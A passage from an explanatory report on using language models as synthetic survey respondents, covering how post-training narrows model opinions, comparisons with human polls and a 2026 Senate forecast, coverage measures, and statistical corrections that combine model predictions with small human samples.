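The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away. For two opposing views, this becomes

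new odds = old odds × exp(βΔ)

where Δ is the difference between their rewards. The reward model learns Δ from people's choices. In the standard version, if a share s of people prefer the first view, then exp(Δ) = s/(1 − s). The new odds are therefore the old odds multiplied by s/(1 − s) raised to the power β.

Suppose a model starts out evenly divided and the reward model has learned the public's preferences perfectly.

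| People who prefer the view | Model's answers, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The model reproduces the real division of opinion only at β = 1. At higher values, its answers become nearly unanimous even when the public is almost evenly split. Raising β is mathematically similar to lowering the temperature, except that the change is in the weights and therefore persists.

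Dierking and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the preferences in the training data. Their reward models learned much smaller differences than the formula for a perfect reward model gives, so larger values of β were needed to produce the same effect. At β = 1,000, the default was on the trained side for 92% of questions when preferences were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of them were reversed, and 70% when 45% were. Disagreement by a quarter of the raters therefore barely changed the model's default answers, because the reward model had learned the majority's general leaning and applied it to nearly every question.

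The formula describes changes in the default better than changes in steerability. With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every β tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest β and fell below 25% at the highest. With RLHF, free-text steerability depended more on the length of training than on β, and was lowest in some of the runs with the strongest penalty for moving away from the original model. In one of those settings, β = 10, the models also put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters. Some of the loss in steerability may therefore be general damage from training rather than resistance to a particular view.

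Dierking and colleagues propose a different training goal, in which the developer sets a target mix of viewpoints and penalises the model for departing from it. In two small trials, rewards pushed the model to one side of one cultural dimension, while the penalty brought the mix of viewpoints on another dimension closer to its target. The trials did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

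### Evidence from released models

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary post-training has similar effects by comparing post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models. In many of the tasks, the model saw one person's earlier answers or ratings and had to predict the next one. Across 76 comparisons of accuracy, the post-trained model did significantly worse in 35 and better in only 7. On general tests of knowledge and ability, it did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2, so post-training had not damaged learning from examples as a whole. The problem arose when the examples called for an answer other than the model's usual one.

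The next table shows results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey. The first figure in each cell is the share of answers the model predicted correctly. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to respondents' real answers, calculated from the reported prediction errors.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1%, 22% | 40.4%, 1.7% | 42.6%, 26% |
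| Qwen3 14B | 41.1%, 18% | 40.6%, 1.3% | 44.3%, 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6%, 21% | 39.4%, 17% | 41.7%, 24% |

Post-training lowered the models' accuracy by only a point or two. But after it, the Gemma and Qwen models put so much probability on their predicted answers that they gave almost none to many of the answers people really chose. A researcher who drew answers from these probabilities would rarely see some common opinions.

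Spectrum Tuning, the method in the last column, trains a base model further in a different way. Each training text describes a task and lists outputs from a single source, such as one person's survey answers, in random order. The model learns to predict each output from the ones before it. Because different people answer differently, it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers at first and narrowing it as it sees more examples. On multiple-choice tasks from sources it had not trained on, its probabilities were better than the base model's in 14 of 15 comparisons, while accuracy was usually about the same. So training beyond the base model doesn't have to reduce steerability. However, this method doesn't produce a chat assistant, so it doesn't show that a developer can build one without reducing steerability.

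Liu and colleagues found that RLHF and DPO made models easier to steer than SFT alone. This need not contradict Sorensen and colleagues' results, because the experiments used different prompts. Liu and colleagues stated the opinion they wanted, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions. Sorensen and colleagues supplied examples, from which the model had to infer what a person would say. Post-training could easily make models better at expressing a stated opinion but worse at inferring a person's answers from examples. Liu and colleagues also tested no base models, so they couldn't measure the effect of post-training as a whole.

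Reward models may be one reason some viewpoints are harder to reach. In RLHF, the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so a reward model could in principle favour different answers for different personas. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open-source reward models on OpinionQA using the three kinds of persona prompt from Santurkar and colleagues. The prompts barely changed how well the rewards matched the opinions of the named group. Effect sizes were between 0.064 and 0.148 (0.1 is usually considered small), and most of the models matched the groups better without steering.

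If a reward model scores answers the same way whoever the persona is, training a language model with it will push every persona toward the same answers, making the model less steerable even if nobody intended that. But Elle did not train any language models with these reward models, so this effect is an inference. The reward models are also old, mostly from 2023, and leading developers may use ones that respond better to context.

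Dierking and colleagues trained each copy on a few hundred questions about a single value, always toward the same side, whereas chatbot developers combine many goals and kinds of data. Developers' data probably includes plenty of requests to write as someone else, and such practice could keep models steerable, much as the recognition exercises restored steerability. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided training can make a view harder to reach, but not that this has happened to any particular view in a deployed model. Bernardelle and Debevc and their colleagues tested only post-trained models, so the difficulty with authoritarian leftists could already have existed in the base models. Giving the same personas to one model at each stage of its real training would show when the difficulty appears.

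## How closely do steered answers match human samples?

Researchers can check a synthetic sample by asking real people the same questions. How closely the answers match depends heavily on whether researchers compare overall percentages, the spread of answers, subgroups or whole respondents.

### Overall percentages

In 2025, Verasight, a survey company, compared 1,500 human survey responses with 1,500 generated by each of several OpenAI models. The models' figures for approval of Donald Trump and for congressional voting intentions differed from the real ones by 4 to 23 percentage points, according to results quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. The models almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people chose.

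Losing 3% of answers matters little for a question about a president, but such losses would matter more for an obscure subject. Suppose 40% of people have no opinion on a trade agreement, while 30% support it and 30% oppose it. If the synthetic respondents all take a side and split evenly, the sample will overstate both support and opposition by 20 points.

Morris, Leff and Enns later ran four experiments for Verasight on methods popular in the industry, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on congressional voting, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

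Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the error had been random, ten times as many respondents would have cut it to about 2.2 points, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Nearly all of the error must therefore have come from mistakes that the synthetic respondents shared.

Newer models did not reliably match human samples more closely. In Verasight's first test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model. Morris and colleagues found no benefit from using newer models, combining several models or adding live news to the prompt, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

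In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, in which Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic surveys made with digital twins to high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly. One problem, which they describe in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, is that synthetic respondents made some answers look nearly universal. A poll with this error might still identify the majority view, but it would hide the people who disagree.

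Verasight and Pew both have a stake in the result, since Verasight sells human surveys and Pew regards speaking to the public as essential to measuring public opinion. But researchers without that stake have found similar faults, including the exaggerated agreement that Lam and colleagues measured in Singapore.

### Why familiar questions go better

Synthetic samples do best on questions pollsters ask often. A model has probably learned from many news reports about Trump's approval rating, some with separate figures for men and women, for Black and White adults, and for supporters of each party. When a persona prompt mentions those traits, the model can come close to the published figures without working out anything about the person. It has no such figures to recall for a question nobody has asked before.

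Polarisation is another possible explanation. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the questions on which synthetic samples did well as highly polarised, as well as frequently asked. Most Republicans approve of Trump and nearly all Democrats disapprove, so a model given a persona's party can usually infer the answer even if its training data included no polls on the subject.

Researchers could separate recall from inference by choosing questions that are either familiar or polarised, but not both. A model that relies on recall should do well on an old question that hardly divides the parties and badly on a new question that divides them sharply. A model that infers answers from party affiliation should show the opposite pattern.

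The distinction matters because recalled figures go out of date. If a model has learned that 45% of people approve of a policy, it may keep producing that figure after support has fallen to 35%. People commission surveys largely to detect such changes. In earlier work by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 got the direction of change wrong for the one election held after its training.

### Forecasting the 2026 Senate elections

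A future election is a good test because its result cannot be in a model's training text. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes such a test in 14 competitive races.

The researchers began with a post-stratification frame, a table that lists 21 million combinations of personal traits and places and how common each one is. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. They then drew 1,000 personas per state from the table and asked GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, for the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

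| | Synthetic samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates' vote shares. If a forecast is 50–50 and the race ends 52–48, the forecast is off by 4 points on the margin and by 2 on each candidate's share. The typical error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It gives large misses extra weight.

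The third row follows from the first two, because the RMSE combines the average lean with the errors that remain around it:

RMSE² = (average lean)² + (typical error without the lean)²

For the synthetic samples, subtracting 5.7² (about 32) from 8.3² (about 69) leaves roughly 36, whose square root is 6.0. The same calculation gives 5.1 for the polls. Therefore, about two-thirds of the difference in squared error between the two methods comes from the synthetic samples' stronger lean toward Republicans.

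This makes the result less decisive than 14 separate races might suggest. A national swing toward one party affects every race, so the average lean in a single election is close to a single observation. In a year when Republicans did unexpectedly well, the same lean might have helped the synthetic samples. With only 14 races, chance could easily explain both the remaining difference, between 6.0 and 5.1 points, and the one extra winner that the polls predicted.

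*A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that the polls also erred, generally getting the direction of the election right but understating the Democrats' advantage. Opinion may also have shifted in the last five weeks before the election, which would count as an error for both methods. Adjusting the personas to the 2024 results may have worsened the synthetic samples' lean by tying them to an election in which Republicans did better, though the comparison cannot confirm this.

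Even so, the test does not support the idea that synthetic samples can replace polls, and Verasight considers elections arguably the method's best case. Party explains most votes, and the personas came from a table that already matched the last election. The researchers also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that was still unpublished. Those answers will allow a similar test on questions other than the Senate vote.

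### Spread and relationships between variables

A sample can have accurate averages even when almost everything else about it is wrong. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) showed this early on with ChatGPT 3.5. They gave the model personas described by demographic and political traits and asked it to rate social and political groups on "feeling thermometers" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then compared its ratings with those in the American National Election Studies.

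The synthetic ratings varied far less than the human ones. The same prompt also produced different results over three months, as Verasight notes in its review of earlier work. A researcher who repeated the survey might have mistaken this change for a change in public opinion. Open-weight models avoid this problem because a researcher can keep and rerun the same version.

Social scientists usually want to know more than an average, such as whether older people feel warmer toward the police than younger people with the same income and politics. A regression answers this with a coefficient, which shows how much the warmth rating changes with one trait while the others stay the same. In *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the coefficients from the synthetic data were wrong, and 32% of those had the opposite sign.

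This can happen even when the average is correct. Suppose younger people rate their warmth toward a group at 60 and older people rate theirs at 40, while the synthetic ratings are 45 for younger people and 55 for older people. If each sample has equal numbers of younger and older people, both average 50, but warmth rises with age in the synthetic sample when it really falls.

Models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 have improved on at least some of this. The 2026 digital twins of Park and colleagues, prompted with interviews and survey answers, gave answers with 87% of the spread of human ones. But more variety does not guarantee accurate relationships between variables. The exaggerated group differences that Chen and colleagues found would make a regression show strong effects where the real ones are weak.

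### Subgroups

An overall percentage can also be right because errors in different groups cancel out. In Verasight's first test, the best results for frequently asked questions were within about four points of the real figures. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that subgroup errors averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest groups. FlowingData reports an error of up to 15 points in Trump's disapproval rating among Black respondents.

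Some of this error comes from the human survey. A group that makes up 2% of 1,500 respondents has only 30 people, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points either way. A 30-point error for such a group is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it seems. A representative US sample of that size would include roughly 180 Black adults, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance in the human survey probably does not explain a 15-point error for that group.

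In Pew's test, errors were also especially large for Black adults and for Republicans. Chapekis and colleagues report that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, which fits the earlier evidence that models rely on stereotypes.

Verasight's Senate test found the opposite problem. Compared with subgroup estimates from the CNN Voter Poll, its synthetic voters usually got the direction of demographic divides right but understated their size. The synthetic and human figures had a correlation of 0.79, but the correlation would have been the same if every synthetic divide had been half as large.

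The errors were largest for young voters, pure independents (those who leaned toward neither party), and people who had not voted in 2024. These people have weaker ties to a party, so a model can infer less from their traits. Argyle and colleagues, using GPT-3, had the same difficulty with pure independents. GPT-3 is six years older than the model in the Senate test.

How researchers turn a model's output into answers may explain part of the disagreement between Pew and Verasight. Suppose a model gives every woman in a sample a 55% probability of voting Democratic and every man a 45% probability. Averaging the probabilities, as Verasight did, produces a 10-point gap between women and men. Recording only each person's most likely vote produces a 100-point gap, because every woman votes Democratic and every man votes Republican. The two tests also covered different subjects, and a method that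 understates divides in voting could exaggerate them on other subjects.

*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses World Values Survey data from Singapore, where ethnicity and religion divide the population into several sizeable groups. GPT-4.1 predicted a subgroup's most common answer 57.4% of the time.

Like any score based on the most common answer, this one doesn't reflect disagreement within the group. It can also penalize small mistakes too heavily. If a subgroup splits 36/34/30 across three options, a model that chooses the second most common answer is only slightly wrong, but it gets the same score as if it had chosen an answer almost nobody gave on another question.

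The models did better with young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, so group size might explain the better results for Chinese personas. But Christians are a minority in Singapore, which suggests that the amount of text about a group worldwide may matter more than its share of the local population.

Tan and colleagues then trained models on more than 20,000 examples of subgroup preferences. This goes beyond steering because it changes a model's weights, but it tests whether the models could learn the missing information. Accuracy on subgroups left out of the training improved by an average of 17.4%, and some of the improvement carried over to free-text answers. But the gap between the best- and worst-represented subgroups widened on measures that account for how far a wrong answer is from the right one, so a model's average score can rise even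 as it represents subgroups less evenly.

### Particular people

Each digital twin is meant to match a real person, so its answers can be compared with that person's. Peng and colleagues made this comparison on 164 outcomes from 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, the twins' answers account for 4% of the variation in people's answers to a question.

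The same data can produce both this figure and the seemingly conflicting one from Park and colleagues, whose digital twins matched about 69% of people's answers. Suppose 80 people out of 100 answer "yes" to a question, and so do 80 of their digital twins. In 67 pairs both say "yes", and in 7 pairs both say "no". The twins match 74% of the answers, but the correlation is only 0.19. Assigning the same 80 "yes" answers to twins at random would match 68% on average.

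A high share of matching answers may therefore come mainly from questions on which most people agree. The twins are given so much personal information so that they can reproduce differences between individuals, and a correlation shows whether they do. The two experiments also used different questions and different kinds of personal data, so one may have produced better twins than the other.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a later version of the work by Peng and colleagues, attributes "five systematic distortions" to digital twins in its title. The study's prompts included a full persona, a summary, demographics alone and an empty persona. The empty persona is a useful control because any accuracy it achieves comes from the model's default answers, not from knowledge of the person.

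### Whole respondents

A silicon sample should contain combinations of opinions similar to those in the population, but it does not need to match particular people. Kumagae and Kaneko developed the respondent coverage gap (RCG) to measure this similarity.

The measure defines the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers to each question. It then calculates the distance from each real person to the closest synthetic respondent. The RCG uses the 95th percentile of these distances, which only one real person in 20 exceeds, so it reflects the people the synthetic sample represents worst.

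Even two human samples do not match perfectly, so Kumagae and Kaneko divide by the equivalent distance among real people:

RCG = distance from real people to the nearest synthetic respondent ÷ distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles. If they are 0.36 and 0.30, the RCG is 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2. An RCG of 1 means the synthetic sample covers the population as well as another human sample would.

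Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey (WVS) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). They divided the respondents into groups, such as women in their thirties, using up to eight traits, and kept only groups with at least 100 people. For each group, they compared samples of 100 real people with 100 synthetic respondents. The models answered one question at a time, and the prompt included up to three of the same synthetic respondent's earlier answers.

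They also built three samples from the human data without using a language model. In one, they drew each answer independently according to the real percentages. If 60% of a group trusts the courts and 30% attends church, each artificial respondent has a 60% chance of trusting the courts and a 30% chance of attending church, regardless of its other answers.

A Gaussian copula keeps the same percentages and also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated. For each respondent, it draws correlated random numbers, one per question, and converts each number into an answer using cut-off points that give the right percentages. The third method, a latent class model, divides people into two types and draws answers independently within each type.

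| Source of the respondents | WVS | WVS, percentages corrected | ANES | ANES, percentages corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
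| Independent draws | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
| Two types of people | 1.105 | – | 1.143 | – |
| Copula | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |
| Another human sample | 1.001 | – | 1.000 | – |

An RCG of 1.27 is a larger gap from 1 than it may seem. Independent draws remove every connection between a person's answers within a group, yet they score 1.158 on the World Values Survey, which is better than all six models.

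The comparison favours the three statistical methods because they use the real answers of the people they are meant to match, so they can't be used without a human survey. The columns with corrected percentages give a fairer comparison. For these, Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers until the percentages for each question matched the human ones, which uses the same information as the independent draws.

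After this correction, all six models did slightly better than independent draws, so they must contain some information about which opinions go together, but not much. On the World Values Survey, the best corrected model closed about a fifth of the gap between independent draws and a human sample, while the copula closed about three-quarters. Dividing people into just two types also worked better than any of the models.

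### Why question-by-question scores miss the problem

Suppose that half of a population answers "yes" to all of 100 questions and the other half answers "no" to all of them. Artificial respondents whose answers are drawn independently for each question will reproduce the 50/50 split on every question, so they will look perfect to a researcher who checks one question at a time. But a typical artificial respondent will say "yes" about 50 times. Among 100 such respondents, even the one who says "yes" most often will probably do so only about 62 or 63 times, and so will differ from every real person on at least 37 questions.

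This result was milder in the real data. Kumagae and Kaneko measured the Jensen-Shannon distance on each question for methods that closely match the human percentages (the copula, the two-type model, the independent draws and the corrected language models). The average distances were all between 0.08 and 0.11, much like those of another human sample. On the World Values Survey, the same methods had RCGs from 1.04 to 1.16.

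Even a score designed to measure relationships between questions failed to detect the problem. On the World Values Survey, independent draws scored 0.994 out of 1, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.995 against each other. Because the score is based on differences between groups, it can show that groups with more churchgoers also have more opponents of abortion, but not whether the churchgoers are the people who oppose abortion. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that shuffling the answers to each question among the people in a group leaves the score unchanged.

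The RCG alone does not show what kind of mistake a model makes, so the researchers also measured the distance in the other direction, from each synthetic respondent to the nearest real person. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.722 on this measure for the World Values Survey, which means its respondents were close to typical real people but did not match the unusual ones. Qwen3.5 9B scored 1.213 on the election survey because it produced some respondents unlike anyone in the human sample.

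These mistakes need different remedies. More varied answers might help a model that produces only typical people, but could hurt one that already invents implausible people. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed each model's RCG by no more than 0.033, while its simulated respondents became less like real people.

Most of the models in the main test were small. The more capable GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested on fewer groups, did slightly better on the election survey than independent draws. Every model improved on both surveys when the prompt included all of a synthetic respondent's earlier answers instead of at most three. No model beat the copula under any of these conditions. The tests covered only Americans. They also did not use life stories, so they don't show whether richer personas would produce more realistic combinations of opinions.

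Adding synthetic respondents always lowers the RCG, because it gives each real person more chances of a close match, but closing the gap this way would take a very large number of them. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real people, independent draws reached 1.003 on the selected World Values Survey groups, while the three open-weight models tested at that size remained between 1.09 and 1.13. If the trend continued, the models would need between 500,000 and 700,000 synthetic respondents per group to cover the population as well as 100 real people do.

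## When can model answers count as evidence about a population?

A thousand people's answers can support a conclusion about a whole country because of how researchers chose those people. Synthetic respondents are not chosen from the population in this way, so anyone who uses their answers to draw conclusions about it needs another reason to trust them.

### What random selection provides

According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling, the organisation finds respondents by picking addresses at random from a list of all home addresses in the United States and writing to the people who live there. This fits the definition of a probability-based sample in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), which requires researchers to select people from a known list, with a known chance above zero. Those chances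 determine how much weight each answer should get. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection represents 10,000 people, while someone with a 1 in 5,000 chance represents 5,000.

Random selection also lets researchers calculate how far chance is likely to move a result:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the share of people who give an answer and n is the number of respondents. If 1,000 respondents split evenly, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and about 95% of such samples will give a share within 3.1 points of the true one. The calculation works for any yes-or-no question, including one nobody has asked before, and doesn't depend on a theory of why people answer as they do.

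Real polls fall short of this ideal. Pew acknowledges that poor weighting made some recent probability-based election polls badly wrong. Recht (2026) points out in *Frontiers in Making up People* that pollsters adjust their results with predictive models because they can't collect truly random samples. Even so, respondents report their own views, and researchers can compare the sample with census figures to see which groups are missing.

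Drawing persona descriptions at random from a census table is no substitute for randomly sampling people, because the answers still come from the model. In the AAPOR task force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples". They suggest that published results include a statement that synthetic responses cannot produce a margin of error.

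The reason is that the formula above covers only random error. For a model with a consistent bias, the typical error is

typical error = √[bias² + p(1 − p) / n]

Suppose that 50% of a population supports a policy, but a model's answers average 55% however many times a researcher runs it.

| Synthetic respondents | Margin of error from the usual formula | Typical error in reality | Chance that the margin includes the true figure |
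|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 7.1 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 5.2 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 5.0 points | almost 0% |

The largest synthetic sample is the most misleading because it looks the most precise. Even a million of these respondents have a typical error of 5 points, the same as a random sample of 100 real people.

### Choosing the prompt and choosing the result

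Survey researchers have always been able to influence results through question wording, but repeating a survey is expensive. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, says a four-week survey costs $20,000. An analyst using language models can try five models with four prompts each in an afternoon and see all 20 results before choosing which to report.

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models' answers with a large survey of Americans' policy opinions and found that the answers were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

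Suppose the 20 versions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points and no bias on average. The highest result will typically be about 9 points too high and the lowest about 9 points too low. If true support for a policy is 50%, its supporters could publish 59% and its opponents 41%, and anyone who repeated either analysis would get the published figure. Real versions share some of their errors, which would narrow the range.

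Even an honest analyst who keeps adjusting a prompt until the answers look plausible will move the answers toward what they already believed. Choosing the prompt whose answers best match human data is better, but the analyst will overstate the accuracy if they measure it on the same data. A fair test fixes the model, prompt and answer format first, then compares the answers with human data that wasn't used to choose them. Publishing the results of every version the analyst tried would also show readers how much the results depended on the choice of version.

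### Measuring an opinion and forecasting an event

Recht argues that much of the confusion about silicon sampling comes from an older disagreement over whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast predicts something that has not happened yet, such as the number of ballots a candidate will receive. A measurement has to correspond to something that already exists. For a poll, that would be the share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today, which is much harder to determine than the number of ballots because there will never be an official count of it.

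A forecaster can use any information that helps. Some experts predict elections from economic growth, the president's approval rating and whether the incumbent is running, without asking anyone how they will vote. Forecasters can legitimately use language models in the same way, and Recht considers models excellent at prediction. He cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

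*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models' predictions correlated strongly with the effects of real experiments but consistently overstated their size. This might not matter to someone choosing the more persuasive of two messages, but it would matter to someone deciding whether either message is worth paying for.

Users can judge how far to trust a forecasting method from its track record. If it has missed the results of 40 similar elections by 6 points on average, they have a rough idea of what to expect from the next one. Unlike a margin of error, this evidence depends on the next case being similar to the earlier ones.

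The only comparable check for an opinion is to ask people, so Morris and colleagues describe synthetic samples as predictions, not measurements, of public opinion. A model's answers can be good evidence of what a survey would find if the same method has predicted earlier surveys on similar questions. But that record of prediction is weakest for new subjects, where we would learn the most from a survey.

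### Asking for a forecast instead of a role

The same distinction matters when writing a prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared three ways of mentioning a country: giving the user's origin ("I am from Jordan"), assigning the model a persona ("Answer as if you are from Jordan"), and requesting a forecast ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"). A fourth version used only the local language and named no country.

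The researchers gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. They recorded one answer per prompt, 21,008 in total, and measured how far each was from the real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought a model's answers to the real ones, compared with the same model's default answers in English. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

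| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of mentioning the country worked about equally well. The forecast was closer than the persona in all 13 combinations for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 of the 13 for Qwen, and in 7 for Claude.

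The improvements are still modest. The forecasting prompt moved GPT-5.4's answers by an average of 0.261 but reduced their distance from the real ones by only 0.073, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a divided population.

This scoring may also have favoured forecasts. On a question with ordered options, the single answer closest to a population's answers is the median. Asking how "someone" from a country would answer may lead a model to give a typical response, and a thousand such responses would show almost no disagreement. The result supports using forecasting prompts to find a country's typical answer, but it doesn't show that they would produce a better set of synthetic respondents.

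Gemini's high score also covers only the forecasting prompts to which it gave a usable answer, and these may not be representative of the full set. It gave a usable answer to only 79.0% of the prompts, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4, and it refused most often in Arabic.

Forecasting helped most for countries whose values differ clearly from the model's defaults, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. It helped GPT-5.4 much less with the United States (0.025), Canada (0.018) and Great Britain (0.010), and made Qwen's answers worse for all three. Answers about religion improved greatly, but trust in institutions remained difficult to forecast. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. An analyst who tested a forecasting prompt on religion in Jordan would expect it to perform much better on trust in government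 elsewhere than it does.

### Correcting a model with a small human sample

A biased model can still improve a survey if researchers have enough human answers to estimate its error. A method called prediction-powered inference makes this precise. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace its logic to older survey statistics. In its simplest form, the estimate is

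estimate = average model answer for a large population file + average of (human answer − model answer) in the survey

Suppose a city surveys 1,000 randomly chosen residents about a new tram line, and 51% support it. A model given each respondent's age, district and income predicts that 60% of them support the line. The same model predicts 62% support when run on the records of all 100,000 residents. It overestimated support among the respondents by 9 points, so the corrected estimate for the city is 62 − 9 = 53%.

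The estimate differs from the survey's own 51% because the model predicted more support in the whole city than among the respondents. Even though it overstates support everywhere, its predictions suggest that the survey happened to reach slightly too few likely supporters. Rearranging the formula makes this clearer:

estimate = human average + λ × (model average for the population − model average for the respondents)

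In the example, this is 51 + λ(62 − 60). λ (lambda) sets how much weight the model's answers get. At λ = 1, the formula gives the 53% above, and at λ = 0 it gives the survey result alone. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains why the model's bias disappears. The two model averages estimate the same quantity, so subtracting one from the other cancels any consistent error.

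The benefit depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the model's answers and those of the individual people it is predicting. If there is no limit on synthetic data, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_M + λ²σ_M²) / n

where σ_H and σ_M are the standard deviations of the human and model answers. This is smallest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_M. Substituting that value leaves (1 − ρ²)σ_H²/n, which is the variance of an ordinary survey multiplied by 1 − ρ². The human sample is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) times its actual size.

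| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Value of the human sample | 1,000 people are worth | Variance multiplied by, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.10 times its size | 1,099 people | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 times its size | 1,333 people | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.78 times its size | 2,778 people | 0.40 |

The last column shows why the weighting matters. If the model's answers vary as much as people's and λ stays at 1, a model with a correlation of 0.3 makes the estimate less precise than the survey alone, and a model with a correlation of 0.5 leaves the precision unchanged.

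These figures set a limit on how much current models can help. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the people they imitated. At that correlation, adding model answers to a survey of 1,000 people would be about as informative as surveying 1,042. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule for planning a study, by which a model that explains half of the variation in people's answers (a correlation of about 0.71) roughly halves the number of people needed. In simulations, the paper's formulas worked well except with fewer than 20 human answers.

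Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, one mainly about opinions and the other about health. They used census data on a much larger group as the population file. Statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by about 7% to 12%, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.26 to 0.33. Language models also helped, but less. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, and larger for averages than for relationships between variables.

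A gain of 10% is useful when each interview is expensive, but it is far too small to replace the interviews. The method also needs human answers to the question under study, and it does not remove any bias in who agreed to take part. Researchers need a separate correction for each subgroup they want to report on. With a correlation of 0.3, the method would make a group of 30 respondents only as informative as a group of 33.

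The correction's main advantage is that a poor model does little harm to the estimate. With a well-chosen λ, a bad prompt yields model answers that correlate weakly with the survey answers, so they add little precision, but they don't bias the estimate. An analyst who tried 20 prompts could still pick the most convenient result, but the corrected results would differ much less than the raw ones. This protection requires keeping the survey answers out of the model's training and prompts. A model that had already seen them would predict the respondents' answers better than other people's, so the correction would be too small.

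### Rules for using synthetic respondents

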